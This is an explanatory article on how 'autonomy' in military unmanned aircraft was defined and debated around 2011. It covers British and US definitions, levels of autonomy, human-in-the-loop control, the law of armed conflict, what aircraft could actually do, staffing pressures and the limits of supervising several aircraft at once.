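# Autonomy in military unmanned aircraft around 2011 and the dispute over machine decisions to use force

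## What did "autonomy" mean for a military aircraft in 2011?

An unmanned aircraft, commonly called a drone, is a recoverable aircraft with no person aboard. A crew flies it from elsewhere over a radio or satellite link, and onboard software does some of the flying. The aircraft, ground station, data links and crew together make up an unmanned aircraft system. By 2011, American and British forces were flying armed unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan every day, and military planners in both countries wanted future aircraft to do more without the crew's help. Lawyers, roboticists, philosophers and campaigners were already arguing over whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Officials made the argument harder to follow by using its central word, "autonomy", to mean quite different things.

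The best-known armed types were the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator*, a contemporary fact sheet, lists a remote crew of two. The pilot controlled the aircraft and commanded the mission, while the sensor operator worked the cameras and weapons. A mission coordinator joined them when needed. A crew member, acting under orders, decided when to fire.

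Most of the crew's work happened far from the aircraft. Under what the U.S. Air Force calls remote split operations, a small team near the war zone handled take-off and landing, and a second crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. In McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, a later article from the campaign against Islamic State, a Predator pilot explains that the satellite lag is "not optimal" for taking off and landing, so the forward team uses a direct radio link. The British arrangement was similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) states that the Royal Air Force had five Reapers in Afghanistan and that its 39 Squadron flew them from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

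### Two official definitions

Official interest in defining autonomy was fairly new. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, reviewed more than 100 American planning documents for MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government. They found that before 2011 officials had mostly used the word loosely to describe more advanced robots. In 2010 the US Air Force listed some attributes of autonomous systems, such as complex decision making, but declined to define them. That same year, NASA defined an autonomous system as one that "resolves choices on its own".

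The UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomy in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, dated 30 March 2011. The ministry meant the note to provoke debate and did not claim a consensus for it, although the army, navy and air force had agreed on the terminology. The note defines an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system must understand "higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action and bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. People can predict its overall activity, but perhaps not each action.

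The next paragraph of the note sets a much higher standard, under which an autonomous aircraft would in effect be self-aware, with the same understanding of its situation as a human being. No aircraft in service or in development came near that. An aircraft with more complicated software would still be automated, however clever it looked, as long as someone could show that it followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. Even an aircraft that completed a whole mission from take-off to landing without human intervention would only be "fully automated".

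The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a 25-year plan for unmanned air, land and sea systems published in October 2011, defined autonomy much less strictly than the British did. Under its definitions, an automatic system can follow a path it is given and correct for small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system can select the behaviour that reaches a goal set by people, including in situations that nobody foresaw. The roadmap expressly allowed such a system to make its decisions by following rules, which would disqualify it from autonomy in the British sense.

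A hypothetical example shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose a crew orders an aircraft to photograph a bridge that it can reach by three routes. Route A is 200 km long but runs through a storm, Route B is 240 km and clear, and Route C is 220 km and passes an enemy radar. The software gives each route one point per kilometre, adds 100 points for a storm and 50 for a radar, and picks the route with the lowest total. A scores 300, B scores 240 and C scores 270, so the aircraft takes B. If the storm had moved from A to B before departure, the totals would have been 200, 340 and 270, and the aircraft would have taken A.

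Under the American definition this aircraft is autonomous, at least in its navigation, because the software derived the path from a goal rather than following one a person drew. Under the British definition it is automated, because anyone with the scoring rule and a weather report can calculate the same route. If a crew member had drawn route B on a map and left an autopilot to hold it against the wind, the aircraft would not have been autonomous under either definition.

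To qualify as autonomous in Britain, the aircraft would need to do more. For example, if it found the bridge destroyed, it might understand that the commander wants to know whether lorries can cross the river, and look for a ford. A sceptic could still answer that a programmer had written a rule for missing bridges, and the British note offers no test for distinguishing understanding from a large enough set of rules.

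Even someone who knows every rule would find it harder to predict an aircraft's behaviour from thousands of sensor readings over a long flight than its choice among three routes. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes elsewhere in the note that predictability will probably fall as missions and surroundings become more complex. The ministry also does not always use its terms consistently. It describes C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as "fully automated" in one paragraph and includes it among "autonomous weapon systems" in another.

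A British official could therefore deny any plan for autonomous aircraft while an American general asked for more autonomy, and both could have had the same machine in mind.

### Levels of autonomy, and the case against them

The American plan also graded autonomy on a four-level scale, which the U.S. Department of Defense described as the most commonly used. The right-hand column below applies each level to the same invented task, searching a valley for a parked lorry.

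| Level | Who does what | Searching the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person makes every decision; the machine may supply information. | The pilot steers, and the sensor operator points the camera and looks for the lorry. |
| 2. Human delegated | A person switches particular functions on and off; the machine runs them in between. | The crew switches on an autopilot that follows a track they have chosen, and watches the picture. |
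| 3. Human supervised | A person gives a general instruction; either the person or the machine can start an action within it. | The crew orders a search, and the software turns the aircraft back for a second look at a lorry-shaped object. |
| 4. Fully autonomous | A person sets a goal; the machine turns it into tasks and performs them. | The crew asks where the lorry is, and the software chooses the height, route and search pattern and reports a position. |

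Even when an aircraft is "fully autonomous" in the Department's sense, people still set its goal. They can also change the goal or step in during an emergency, although the Department warned of "significant time delays" before that happens. The Department hoped that an aircraft's level of autonomy would shift during a flight with the crew's workload, which engineers call sliding autonomy.

The scale works better for a single function than for a whole aircraft. An aircraft circling over that valley could operate at three levels at once. An autopilot flies the circle (level 2). Software searches the video and swings the camera towards anything that moves, under a general instruction from the crew (level 3). A crew member decides whether to fire and releases the weapon (level 1). A single level for the whole aircraft would not show that a person makes the decision to fire, the fact that matters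 most in a dispute about killing.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, made a similar complaint at length in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) that the Board thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, but the Board objected to the scales used to describe it. It traced many of them to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who had developed a vocabulary for NASA to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Planners had turned his description into a series of milestones for successive generations of machines.

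The Board argued that the ladder implied that a vehicle stays at one level for an entire mission, when in practice some functions need a person while the computer handles others. In its view, the ladder also drew designers' attention to the computer and away from the operator. The resulting designs were brittle, working only in the conditions their makers expected, and the services then needed extra staff to make up for their failures. The Board also thought that years of argument over definitions had wasted time and money and increased fears of uncontrolled machines.

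It still defined autonomy, very broadly, as any capability that people delegate to the machine. This removes the distinction that both 2011 texts had drawn. An autopilot following a hand-drawn route would count as autonomous under this definition, but not under the British text or the Pentagon's own plan from nine months earlier.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers ask three questions about each system instead of using levels of autonomy. The first is whose work the software takes over, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the commander of the mission. The second is when in the mission it helps, since landing and changing a plan in mid-flight make different demands. The third is what the designers are giving up in return. The Board listed five such trade-offs, including one between the best result in familiar conditions and resilience in unfamiliar ones.

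These questions are more useful than a number for understanding the aircraft on its way to the bridge. The route software relieves the pilot during the journey but does nothing over the bridge. It finds the best route as long as the scoring rule covers every danger, but it could choose badly if the enemy brought up one that the rule left out.

The approach persisted to some extent inside the Pentagon. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, still started from the Board's definition and three-part framework. The approach is useful to people who design and buy software, but it does little for anyone worried about weapons. The Board's reassurance that humans supervise every autonomous system "at some level" would be true even of an aircraft whose commander sent it out in the morning and learned in the evening what it had hit.

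### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms addresses that worry more directly by describing how much control a person has when the machine acts. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until the person approves each action. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The UK Ministry of Defence used "on the loop" for a pilot who monitors a largely automated aircraft instead of controlling it directly, and observed that this pilot will know less about what the aircraft is doing from moment to moment.

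Suppose an aircraft's software has marked a lorry as a target. With a person in the loop, the aircraft does not fire until a crew member approves. With a person on the loop, the software might give thirty seconds' notice of an attack and carry it out unless a crew member stops it. With people out of the loop, the crew learns of the attack afterwards. A person can prevent the attack in the first two cases, but only if the crew is paying attention and the data link is working in the second. If the crew is distracted or the link fails (known as lost link), an aircraft with a person in the loop will not attack, while one with a person on the loop will, unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire.

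Whether a person is on or out of the loop depends as much on the time available to intervene as on the system's design. A supervisor with a stop button and two seconds to use it is nominally on the loop but arguably out of it in practice. C-RAM is close to this boundary, since the British argument for running it in automatic mode is that a person has too little time to start a response to an incoming mortar round. The fourth American level, in which human intervention is delayed, could fall on either side.

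None of this depends on how sophisticated the machine is. A gun that follows a few simple rules can fire with people out of the loop, and an aircraft with very advanced navigation can keep a person in the loop for every shot. Likewise, an autonomous weapon system, the central term in the later policy debate, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, and it does not have to be self-aware.

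The UK Ministry of Defence thought it was only "a small technical step" from an aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to one that fires based on its own sensor data. It considered that this step would be lawful provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict and satisfied the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire.

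### The law that governs an attack

The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight. It rests largely on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. It has two branches: weapons law, which covers whether a weapon and its normal uses are lawful at all, and targeting law, which covers whether a particular use is lawful on a particular mission. Both apply to unmanned aircraft because, as the UK Ministry of Defence explained, somebody commands them, just as somebody commands a manned aircraft. British Reaper crews in Afghanistan worked under the same rules of engagement as the pilots of manned aircraft.

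Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Before attacking a lorry, a crew therefore needs grounds for believing that it serves the enemy's forces. Its resemblance to lorries the enemy uses is weak evidence.

The legal rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no agreed way to measure one against the other, so a commander has to weigh them case by case, based on what he or she knows before the attack.

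Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians before firing. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare them, which includes verifying that the target is military and taking all feasible measures to keep civilian losses down. An aircraft that can circle for hours makes this easier, because its crew has time to check a target repeatedly and even consult a legal adviser.

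Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it, so reviewers have to judge how the weapon will behave in places they have not seen. In Britain that task fell to the legal team at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which also published the doctrine note with the British definition of autonomy.

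## What could unmanned aircraft do by themselves in 2011?

In 2011 military unmanned aircraft were far better at flying themselves than at interpreting what their cameras showed. Software could hold altitude, follow a route and, on some types, take off and land. It could also flag things for the crew to examine. People decided what counted as a target, and they made every decision to fire from the armed aircraft over Afghanistan.

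The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in a March 2011 doctrine note that automation already let crews operate most unmanned aircraft instead of continuously piloting them. All but the simplest missions were still only partly automated, with a person overseeing most of what the aircraft did. The ministry advised anyone who called an aircraft "partially automated" to list which functions they meant. This was sensible because the types in service differed a good deal, and the most heavily armed were not the most automated.

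### Take-off, route and landing

Unmanned aircraft differed most clearly in how they landed. The U.S. Department of Defense recognised three methods: a remote pilot landing by eye, a remote pilot landing with some visual assistance, and the aircraft landing itself.

The British Army's Hermes 450, a surveillance aircraft of about 450 kg, flew from Camp Bastion in Afghanistan. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, it took off and landed automatically using satellite positioning, and a cable on the runway brought it to a stop. Its more capable successor, Watchkeeper, was due in service at the end of 2011. Operators could program its entire mission on the ground, from take-off to landing, and control two aircraft at once from one ground station.

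The forward team still had to land the Predator and Reaper, although both were armed and the Reaper weighed about ten times as much as a Hermes. The team was needed because of the satellite delay, which matters mainly when somebody is steering the aircraft. The Reaper had a separate colour camera in its nose to help the pilot fly it.

The use of a forward team does not prove that an aircraft needed a person at the controls, however. A forward team also launched and recovered Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that flies at very high altitude, while a crew in the United States controlled the mission. Coombs, who ran the U.S. Air Force office that bought the Predator and Reaper, described this arrangement in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a lecture from early 2010.

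A chart that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduced from American work roughly compares the autonomy of unmanned aircraft on a scale of ten levels. The first level is remote guidance. At the next three, an aircraft diagnoses its own faults, adapts to failures and flight conditions, and replans its route on board. The remaining six concern groups of aircraft, ending with fully autonomous swarms. The Predator ranks below several other aircraft, including Global Hawk, the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter and the Army's ER/MP, a development of the Predator later named Gray Eagle.

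The chart gives each aircraft a single position, like the ladders that the Defense Science Board criticised a year later. It also uses a different definition of autonomy from the British one, as the ministry warned. Still, it is consistent with the evidence on how the aircraft landed. The Predator had become a symbol of robotic warfare, but it was less automated than several lesser-known aircraft.

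Nearly all of these aircraft could follow a route once airborne. Finn wrote in *A future for drones*, a 2011 Washington Post report, that American drones over Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen could already move automatically from point to point. He could not establish what else, if anything, they did automatically. The technology was also spreading to simpler machines. The UK Ministry of Defence described a small cargo aircraft from the company Flying Robots that could carry 250 kg of supplies along a programmed route, drop them or land with them, and return by itself.

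Following a route is much easier if nothing unexpected happens. The U.S. Department of Defense gave the example of a volcanic eruption, when nobody can reliably predict at the start where the ash will go. The Department thought autonomous software might have difficulty recognising and avoiding the affected airspace. A pilot who hears about the eruption on the news can at least consider whether it affects the flight.

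Avoiding other aircraft was a more everyday problem. Pilots must legally look out for other traffic and avoid it, and an unmanned aircraft needs sensors and software to do the same, a capability called sense and avoid. In 2011 no regulator had approved such a system. The UK Ministry of Defence called this a chicken-and-egg problem because manufacturers had no standard to build to, and regulators would not write one until they saw what manufacturers could offer.

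Even an unmanned aircraft that could cross a continent by itself could not share airspace with light aeroplanes under the ordinary rules. Unmanned aircraft therefore normally flew in airspace that the authorities had reserved for them, or in war zones where the military controlled the sky. NATO expected its own Global Hawks to leave Sicily by climbing inside reserved airspace to about 50,000 feet and then flying above other air traffic.

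Engineers had begun to automate harder manoeuvres, such as refuelling in flight. One experimental system used precise satellite positioning to bring an unmanned aircraft up to a tanker, but people kept authority over the key stages. Another, which used a camera to find lights on the tanker's refuelling basket, had worked in laboratory tests with light turbulence.

### When the link fails

The UK Ministry of Defence reported that most unmanned aircraft systems already had instructions for what to do if the aircraft lost contact with its crew. The aircraft would circle where it was while trying to restore communications, or it would return to base.

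Suppose a surveillance aircraft loses its satellite link on the way to photograph a bridge. Its software detects the loss and follows the steps its crew programmed in advance. The aircraft circles while the software tries to reconnect. If the signal returns, the crew resumes the mission; otherwise, the aircraft flies its stored route home. A Watchkeeper can then land itself, but a Predator needs someone at the base to establish a direct link and land it.

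This routine is automation in the strict British sense, and civil regulators wanted that kind of predictability. But circling is safe only if the airspace is empty, which the aircraft cannot check for itself, and following the stored route is safe only if conditions along it have not changed. The ministry therefore treated the data link as potentially critical to an unmanned aircraft's safety, even where the same link on a manned aircraft would affect only the success of the mission.

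The ministry mentioned three ways to depend less on a single link: programming the mission in advance, relaying signals through another aircraft, and handing control from one ground station to another.

The ministry cited a Los Angeles Times report of July 2010, which said that 38 Predators and Reapers had been lost in Iraq and Afghanistan and another nine in training at bases in the United States. The newspaper counted 79 accidents in all. The ministry also cited NATO's 1999 air campaign in the former Yugoslavia, when Serbian air defences shot down 15 unmanned aircraft and NATO lost two manned ones.

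In a footnote, the ministry added that manned and unmanned aircraft had similar loss rates per thousand flying hours, and that the totals were high because unmanned aircraft flew so much, but it did not give the rates. Coombs reported that the American aircraft had flown 769,000 hours by the end of February 2010, 697,000 by the Predator and 72,000 by the Reaper. Forty-seven losses over that time is about one for every 16,000 hours. This is only an order of magnitude because the dates of the losses and the hours do not quite match, and it cannot confirm the ministry's claim without a figure for manned aircraft.

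Comparing losses per flight hour may also make the Reaper look safer than it was. A Reaper on an 18-hour sortie lands once, while manned aircraft flying two-hour sorties would land nine times in the same number of hours. If many accidents happen during landing, equal losses per hour would mean the Reaper had a worse record per landing. The totals also do not separate lost links from engine failures or pilots' mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well the automation worked.

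### Finding a target and firing at it

Automatic target recognition was much less mature than automatic flight. The UK Ministry of Defence thought software could already pick out some simple objects, such as a particular class of warship or a tank in open surroundings. Most of the objects that mattered in Afghanistan were harder to recognise. The ministry expected recognition of difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd or one vehicle in a queue of traffic, to become achievable over the following two five-year planning periods.

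The U.S. Department of Defense was similarly cautious, writing that the capabilities an aircraft would need to understand a complex environment were not yet available. The aircraft would have to combine several sensors and decide how far to trust each one. A camera is better than radar for identifying an object, but radar is better for measuring its distance, and a camera pointing at the sun is no use for either. Software would have to notice the problem and rely more on another sensor. As a possible near-term step, the Department listed software that would alert analysts to potential threats by spotting changes in a scene or recognising targets.

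Crews did have help with searching. The Hermes 450's camera could track a target, and the Reaper carried a radar that detected movement on the ground. Finn reported that computers were sifting the large volume of data from drones to suggest targets, "or at least objects of interest". A lorry detected by radar is an object of interest because it is moving, but it becomes a target only when someone has grounds to think it belongs to the enemy.

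A hypothetical strike by a British Reaper shows which steps people carried out. The aircraft circles over a valley on autopilot, and its radar detects a moving lorry. The sensor operator turns the cameras towards it and compares the daylight and infrared pictures. The crew follows the lorry for two hours, sees men unload what look like rockets, and consults a legal adviser about a house nearby. The crew judges that an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, obtains any authority those rules require, and releases a missile. The sensor operator keeps a laser on the lorry while the missile steers itself towards the reflected light.

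The autopilot, the radar and the missile all work automatically at some point in this sequence, but none of them selects the lorry for attack. The U.S. Department of Defense stated that on its own armed unmanned systems, too, a person decided whether to use force and chose the specific target. That placed these systems at the lowest level of the department's autonomy scale for this function, whatever their autopilots could do. The person who decides need not be in the crew. Finn reported that for the CIA's strikes in Pakistan, the decision rested with the agency's director.

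### The experimental aircraft

Predators and Reapers flew slowly over countries whose insurgents had no air force and few ways to reach them. Coombs warned that this would not last and that aircraft for defended airspace would need a different design. Several governments were paying for experimental jets to find out what that design might be.

Northrop Grumman built the X-47B for the U.S. Navy to test whether an unmanned combat aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, it first flew in February 2011, and the Navy planned trials on a carrier's deck for 2013. The Navy hoped to have unmanned aircraft in its carrier air wings by 2018 and to start replacing its Super Hornet fighters with them in 2025.

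Britain's Taranis was about the size of a Hawk training jet. A team led by BAE Systems showed it in public in July 2010 but had not yet flown it when the ministry published its note. The contract was worth £124 million, of which industry paid about a quarter. Its main purpose was to teach British companies how to build stealth into an unmanned aircraft, using existing automation and sensors. Taranis could not drop weapons but was to simulate their release during a realistic mission. France was running a comparable programme, nEUROn, and the ministry saw scope for the two countries to share the cost and risk.

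A more conventional British aircraft, Mantis, had already flown in Australia in October 2009. It was propeller-driven, with a 22-metre wingspan, and was designed to stay airborne for more than a day and eventually to carry weapons. BAE Systems gave it extensive onboard automation, but a person would still control it by satellite.

These projects were better evidence of ambition than of machine judgement. Landing on a moving ship or evading radar is very difficult, but the task can be specified in advance in terms of position, speed and signal strength. Popular Science's *Killer Drones*, a commentary on Finn's report, claimed that software for evading air defences and carrying out such missions already existed, but that people did not trust it enough to use it. It did not name the software or describe any test. It conceded that robots could not reliably tell a surrendering soldier from a hostile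 one, which seems a good reason for the lack of trust.

### The test at Fort Benning

In October 2010, researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute came closer to the disputed ability with a search that had no human help, using two small aircraft and a driverless car at Fort Benning, a U.S. Army base in Georgia. Georgia Tech's *Two Robotic Aircraft & Ground Vehicle Collaborate at Rodeo* (2010) said the vehicles would use their onboard computers to perform "a complex, interactive mission without human intervention". The aircraft had nine-foot wingspans and the car was a Porsche Cayenne, according to BetaNews' *Georgia Tech researchers give robots ability to think amongst themselves* (2010).

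According to Finn, the two aircraft took off, climbed to 800 and 1,000 feet and criss-crossed the base looking for an orange, green and blue tarpaulin. After about 20 minutes, a computer on one of them recognised the tarpaulin in pictures from its camera. That aircraft contacted the other, which flew over and examined the object with its own sensors. One of the aircraft then signalled to the car to take a close look from the ground. In the design that BetaNews described, the aircraft passed on the target's satellite coordinates and the car found its own way there.

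The impressive part was the cooperation. Three machines of two different kinds divided up a job, passed each other the result and checked it twice, without anyone telling them what to do next. The second check is useful because a misleading effect of the light in one camera's image may not appear in an image taken from a different angle.

Recognising the tarpaulin was much less of an achievement. It was brightly coloured, the researchers knew in advance what it looked like, and nobody was trying to conceal it. The system carried no weapon, and the test involved no civilians. One successful search also does not show how often the software would miss a tarpaulin or mistake something else for one. Charles Pippin, a scientist on the project, admitted to Finn that the tarpaulin was "a rather simple target" and asked people to think of it as a stand-in. He imagined ten aircraft in the air during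 an emergency, with no time for a person to assign tasks to each one.

Commentators drew larger conclusions from the work. Finn suggested that it laid the ground for drones that would identify a person by face recognition and launch a missile. Popular Science went further, wrongly claiming that the software could already make "life or death decisions" about targets and lacked only the ability to fire. The software matched a pattern of colours, so adding a missile would only have let it attack tarpaulins. To attack a person lawfully, it would have needed to recognise one of the ministry's difficult objects and then judge whether that person was a fighter, whether he was surrendering and who was standing beside him. The same commentary put battlefield use at least a decade away, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the software lacked only the ability to fire.

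Scientific American's *Mini unmanned aircraft embark on missions with a Porsche named Sting* (2010) described more modest uses: finding a suspect, looking into a bomb threat or testing the air for toxic chemicals.

Johann Borenstein, who ran the mobile robotics laboratory at the University of Michigan, told Finn that autonomy was "the Achilles' heel of robotics". He said universities and companies had worked on it for over 20 years, yet every military robot was still remote-controlled, without "the smallest amount of autonomy". Autonomy required common sense, he said, which he did not expect robots to have within 50 years.

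Borenstein's claim about remote control was false if taken literally. Watchkeeper could fly a whole mission on a stored program, and Finn's own article described drones moving automatically between points. The claim is easier to defend if Borenstein meant that no military robot in use could handle a situation its programmers had not foreseen, an ability close to what the British meant by autonomy.

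Borenstein's forecast was also an outlier. The UK Ministry of Defence reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence, as distinct from clever automation, would arrive in between five and 15 years, though it acknowledged some estimates were much later. Neither Borenstein nor the ministry proposed a test for when common sense or artificial intelligence had arrived.

*Battle Lab, Georgia Tech test UAS technology* (Duke, 2013) describes further trials by the Georgia Tech researchers at Fort Benning. They used off-the-shelf airframes and autopilots, and the institute added a computer to each aircraft for cooperative behaviour. GTRI's *Multiple UAVs perform autonomous formation flight* (August 2014) reports that the team had moved on to flying in formation. The lead aircraft broadcast its position several times a second, and two followers calculated how to hold their places behind it.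 Pippin had talked of ten aircraft responding to an emergency. Three years later his team was flying three in a prearranged pattern, and he said that even getting several into the air quickly was a logistical problem.

### Weapons that already fired by themselves

By 2011, some machines had been allowed to fire by themselves for decades. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged that year that it had long operated defensive weapons on ships and at bases with modes that let the machine act under a person's supervision. These weapons were at the third of the department's four levels of autonomy, while its armed drones, which drew far more protest, were at the first.

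Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, and its land-based relative C-RAM are the clearest examples. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that both were in use in Afghanistan and had passed a legal review. The ministry argued that a person would not have time to respond, and that leaving C-RAM's automatic mode off would cause more harm than the weapon itself might be expected to cause.

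The argument is persuasive when the target is a mortar round, which is in flight, behaves like very few other things in the sky, and has nobody inside it. A mistake would mainly endanger passing aircraft and anyone underneath. The argument does not carry over to a drone looking for a lorry, because the lorry looks like other lorries and may have a civilian driver, and the drone's crew can often wait another hour before deciding.

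Finn also mentioned a semi-autonomous cannon in South Africa that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed nine soldiers on its own side. He wrote that armed robotic sentries in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea had "some degree of autonomy", but did not say whether they could fire without a person's approval.

The UK Ministry of Defence thought that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around. It believed that data from two British air-launched missiles, Brimstone and ALARM, would apply directly to unmanned aircraft in such conditions. It did not expect the data to help much on long missions over towns and coastlines, where it thought future aircraft would mostly have to work.

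The ministry did not count missiles as unmanned aircraft. It classed as a weapon any machine designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back. This is a reasonable way to organise an air force's inventory, but it can mislead in an argument about machine decisions, because a government could truthfully promise that no unmanned aircraft would choose its own targets while buying missiles that did.

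The ministry expected that unmanned aircraft would "inevitably" be able to find and attack moving targets independently, with appropriate regard for civilians, but "probably not much before 2030". Elsewhere in the same note, it described firing on the aircraft's own sensor data as only a small technical step. The two statements are compatible because connecting a target detector to a missile was easy in 2011, but building a detector that could lawfully be used this way was expected to take about two decades.

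## Why did armed forces want more autonomy?

The most pressing official reason for wanting more autonomy was staffing, which had little to do with deciding when to fire. Unmanned aircraft took a great many people to run, commanders kept asking for more aircraft, and American planners did not expect to get enough people. The planners also argued that satellite links were vulnerable and short of capacity, that machines could decide faster than people, that remotely flown aircraft would struggle against an enemy with good air defences, and that autonomy would save money.

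These arguments support different kinds of autonomy. Software that flies an aircraft to and from its patrol area eases the shortage of people and leaves every decision to fire with the crew. The arguments from speed and jamming can extend to the use of force, because an aircraft that cannot wait for its crew's decision, or cannot contact them, must either hold fire or decide for itself whether to shoot.

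### The shortage of people

The US Air Force measured its unmanned aircraft operations in combat air patrols. Each patrol keeps one aircraft on station around the clock, which takes several aircraft and crews. The US Department of Defense reported in its 2011 roadmap that the Air Force was aiming for 65 patrols and needed 1,750 pilots to maintain them, or about 27 per patrol.

A rough calculation accounts for some of the 27. Suppose the base is four hours' flight from the patrol area and each sortie lasts 20 hours. Each aircraft then spends 12 hours on station, so the patrol takes two sorties and 40 flying hours a day, or 280 a week. If each pilot flies 30 hours a week, the patrol needs about nine pilots. The other 18 presumably included forward teams, instructors, supervisors, people on leave or in training, and part-timers in the National Guard and Reserve.

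Commanders wanted more patrols because the aircraft could watch one place for long periods. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, gave the example of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Predators spent 6,000 hours finding and tracking him, and two F-16s then took six minutes to bomb him (*Roadmap for Robotics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009). Deptula also said that combat missions by the larger unmanned aircraft had grown by more than 600 per cent in six years (Gilmore, *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*).

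General Norton Schwartz, the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2010 that the trend "cannot continue indefinitely". He wanted automation to reduce the number of people needed both to operate the aircraft and to process their data. Processing mattered because pilots were a small part of the workforce. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) estimated how many people the service would need for 50 Predator and Reaper patrols, a few Global Hawk patrols and some units with small aircraft.

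| Work | People needed |
|---|---|
| Maintaining the aircraft | about 5,500 |
| Processing and analysing what they collect | about 5,300 |
| Piloting the larger aircraft | about 1,650 |
| Operating their cameras and other sensors | about 1,440 |
| Coordinating intelligence for the crews | about 900 |
| Operating small unmanned aircraft | about 680 |

The Air Force gave the total as nearly 15,000, though these rounded figures add up to 15,470. Pilots made up about 11 per cent of the workforce, so an aircraft that needed no pilot would still have required roughly nine-tenths of these people.

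The larger potential labor saving was among the analysts who watched video from the aircraft. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in November 2010 that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" trying to spot a single target, and called this a waste of manpower. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, analysts used most video as it arrived and then stored it without studying it fully. The Department hoped that software would eventually pick out faces in video, and key words or particular voices in intercepted communications.

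Bobby Junker of the Office of Naval Research, who led a Pentagon steering group on autonomy, wrote in *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (2011) that the amount of surveillance data was pushing analysis "beyond human scale". His targets were to halve the staff directing surveillance of a notional 100 square miles by 2016, and to cover 1,000 square miles by 2018 without adding anyone. For machines that people only supported, he put the ideal number of support staff at zero.

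There are good reasons to doubt that automation would cut staff by nearly this much. Brittle designs had already required extra staff, as the Defense Science Board complained. The U.S. Department of Defense itself cited the psychologist Donald Norman's point that automated help changes a task as well as making it easier. If automation halved the staff needed to provide video, commanders might also ask for twice as much of it, which would cancel the saving.

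New sensors increased the amount of video that armed forces had to sort. By 2009 the US Air Force was introducing cameras that let one aircraft watch a five-mile area instead of a single spot, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the Flight Plan and took its name from "remotely piloted aircraft", the service's preferred term by then, estimated that sensor data would grow by more than 5,000 per cent as patrols increased. Sorting the video was still a problem in 2017, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which began by training software to recognise objects in drone footage.

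### How many aircraft can one person control?

The most direct way to reduce the number of pilots needed was to have each one control several aircraft. This is a form of supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors automated machines instead of steering them by hand. Researchers including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out".

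Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then takes to deal with it. The estimate is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can search a valley by itself for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. One operator can then handle an estimated five aircraft (12 ÷ 3 + 1). After three minutes with the first aircraft, the operator spends 12 minutes on the other four, at three minutes each. By then the first has been alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again. In the formula, 12 ÷ 3 is the other four aircraft and the "+ 1" is the first.

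The schedule has no slack, so it works only if the aircraft need help one after another and the operator notices at once and remembers what each one was doing. If all five need help in the same minute, the last waits 12 minutes. That may not matter if it is circling over an empty field, but a lorry it was following could be several miles away by then.

The engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied these delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They distinguished between the time an aircraft waits while the operator works out what is happening, while it is in a queue behind other aircraft, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The fan-out formula adds this waiting time to interaction time in the denominator. If each aircraft in the example waits one minute in the queue and two minutes unnoticed, the calculation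 becomes 12 ÷ (3 + 1 + 2) + 1, and the operator can handle three aircraft instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which people supervised several identical aircraft working independently. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Software that acted unless the operator objected should have removed most of the queueing, yet the prediction still fell by 36 per cent. The percentages apply only to that simulation and its tasks, but the reason for the drop seems general. Better software shortens queues, but it may also give the operator less reason to keep watching.

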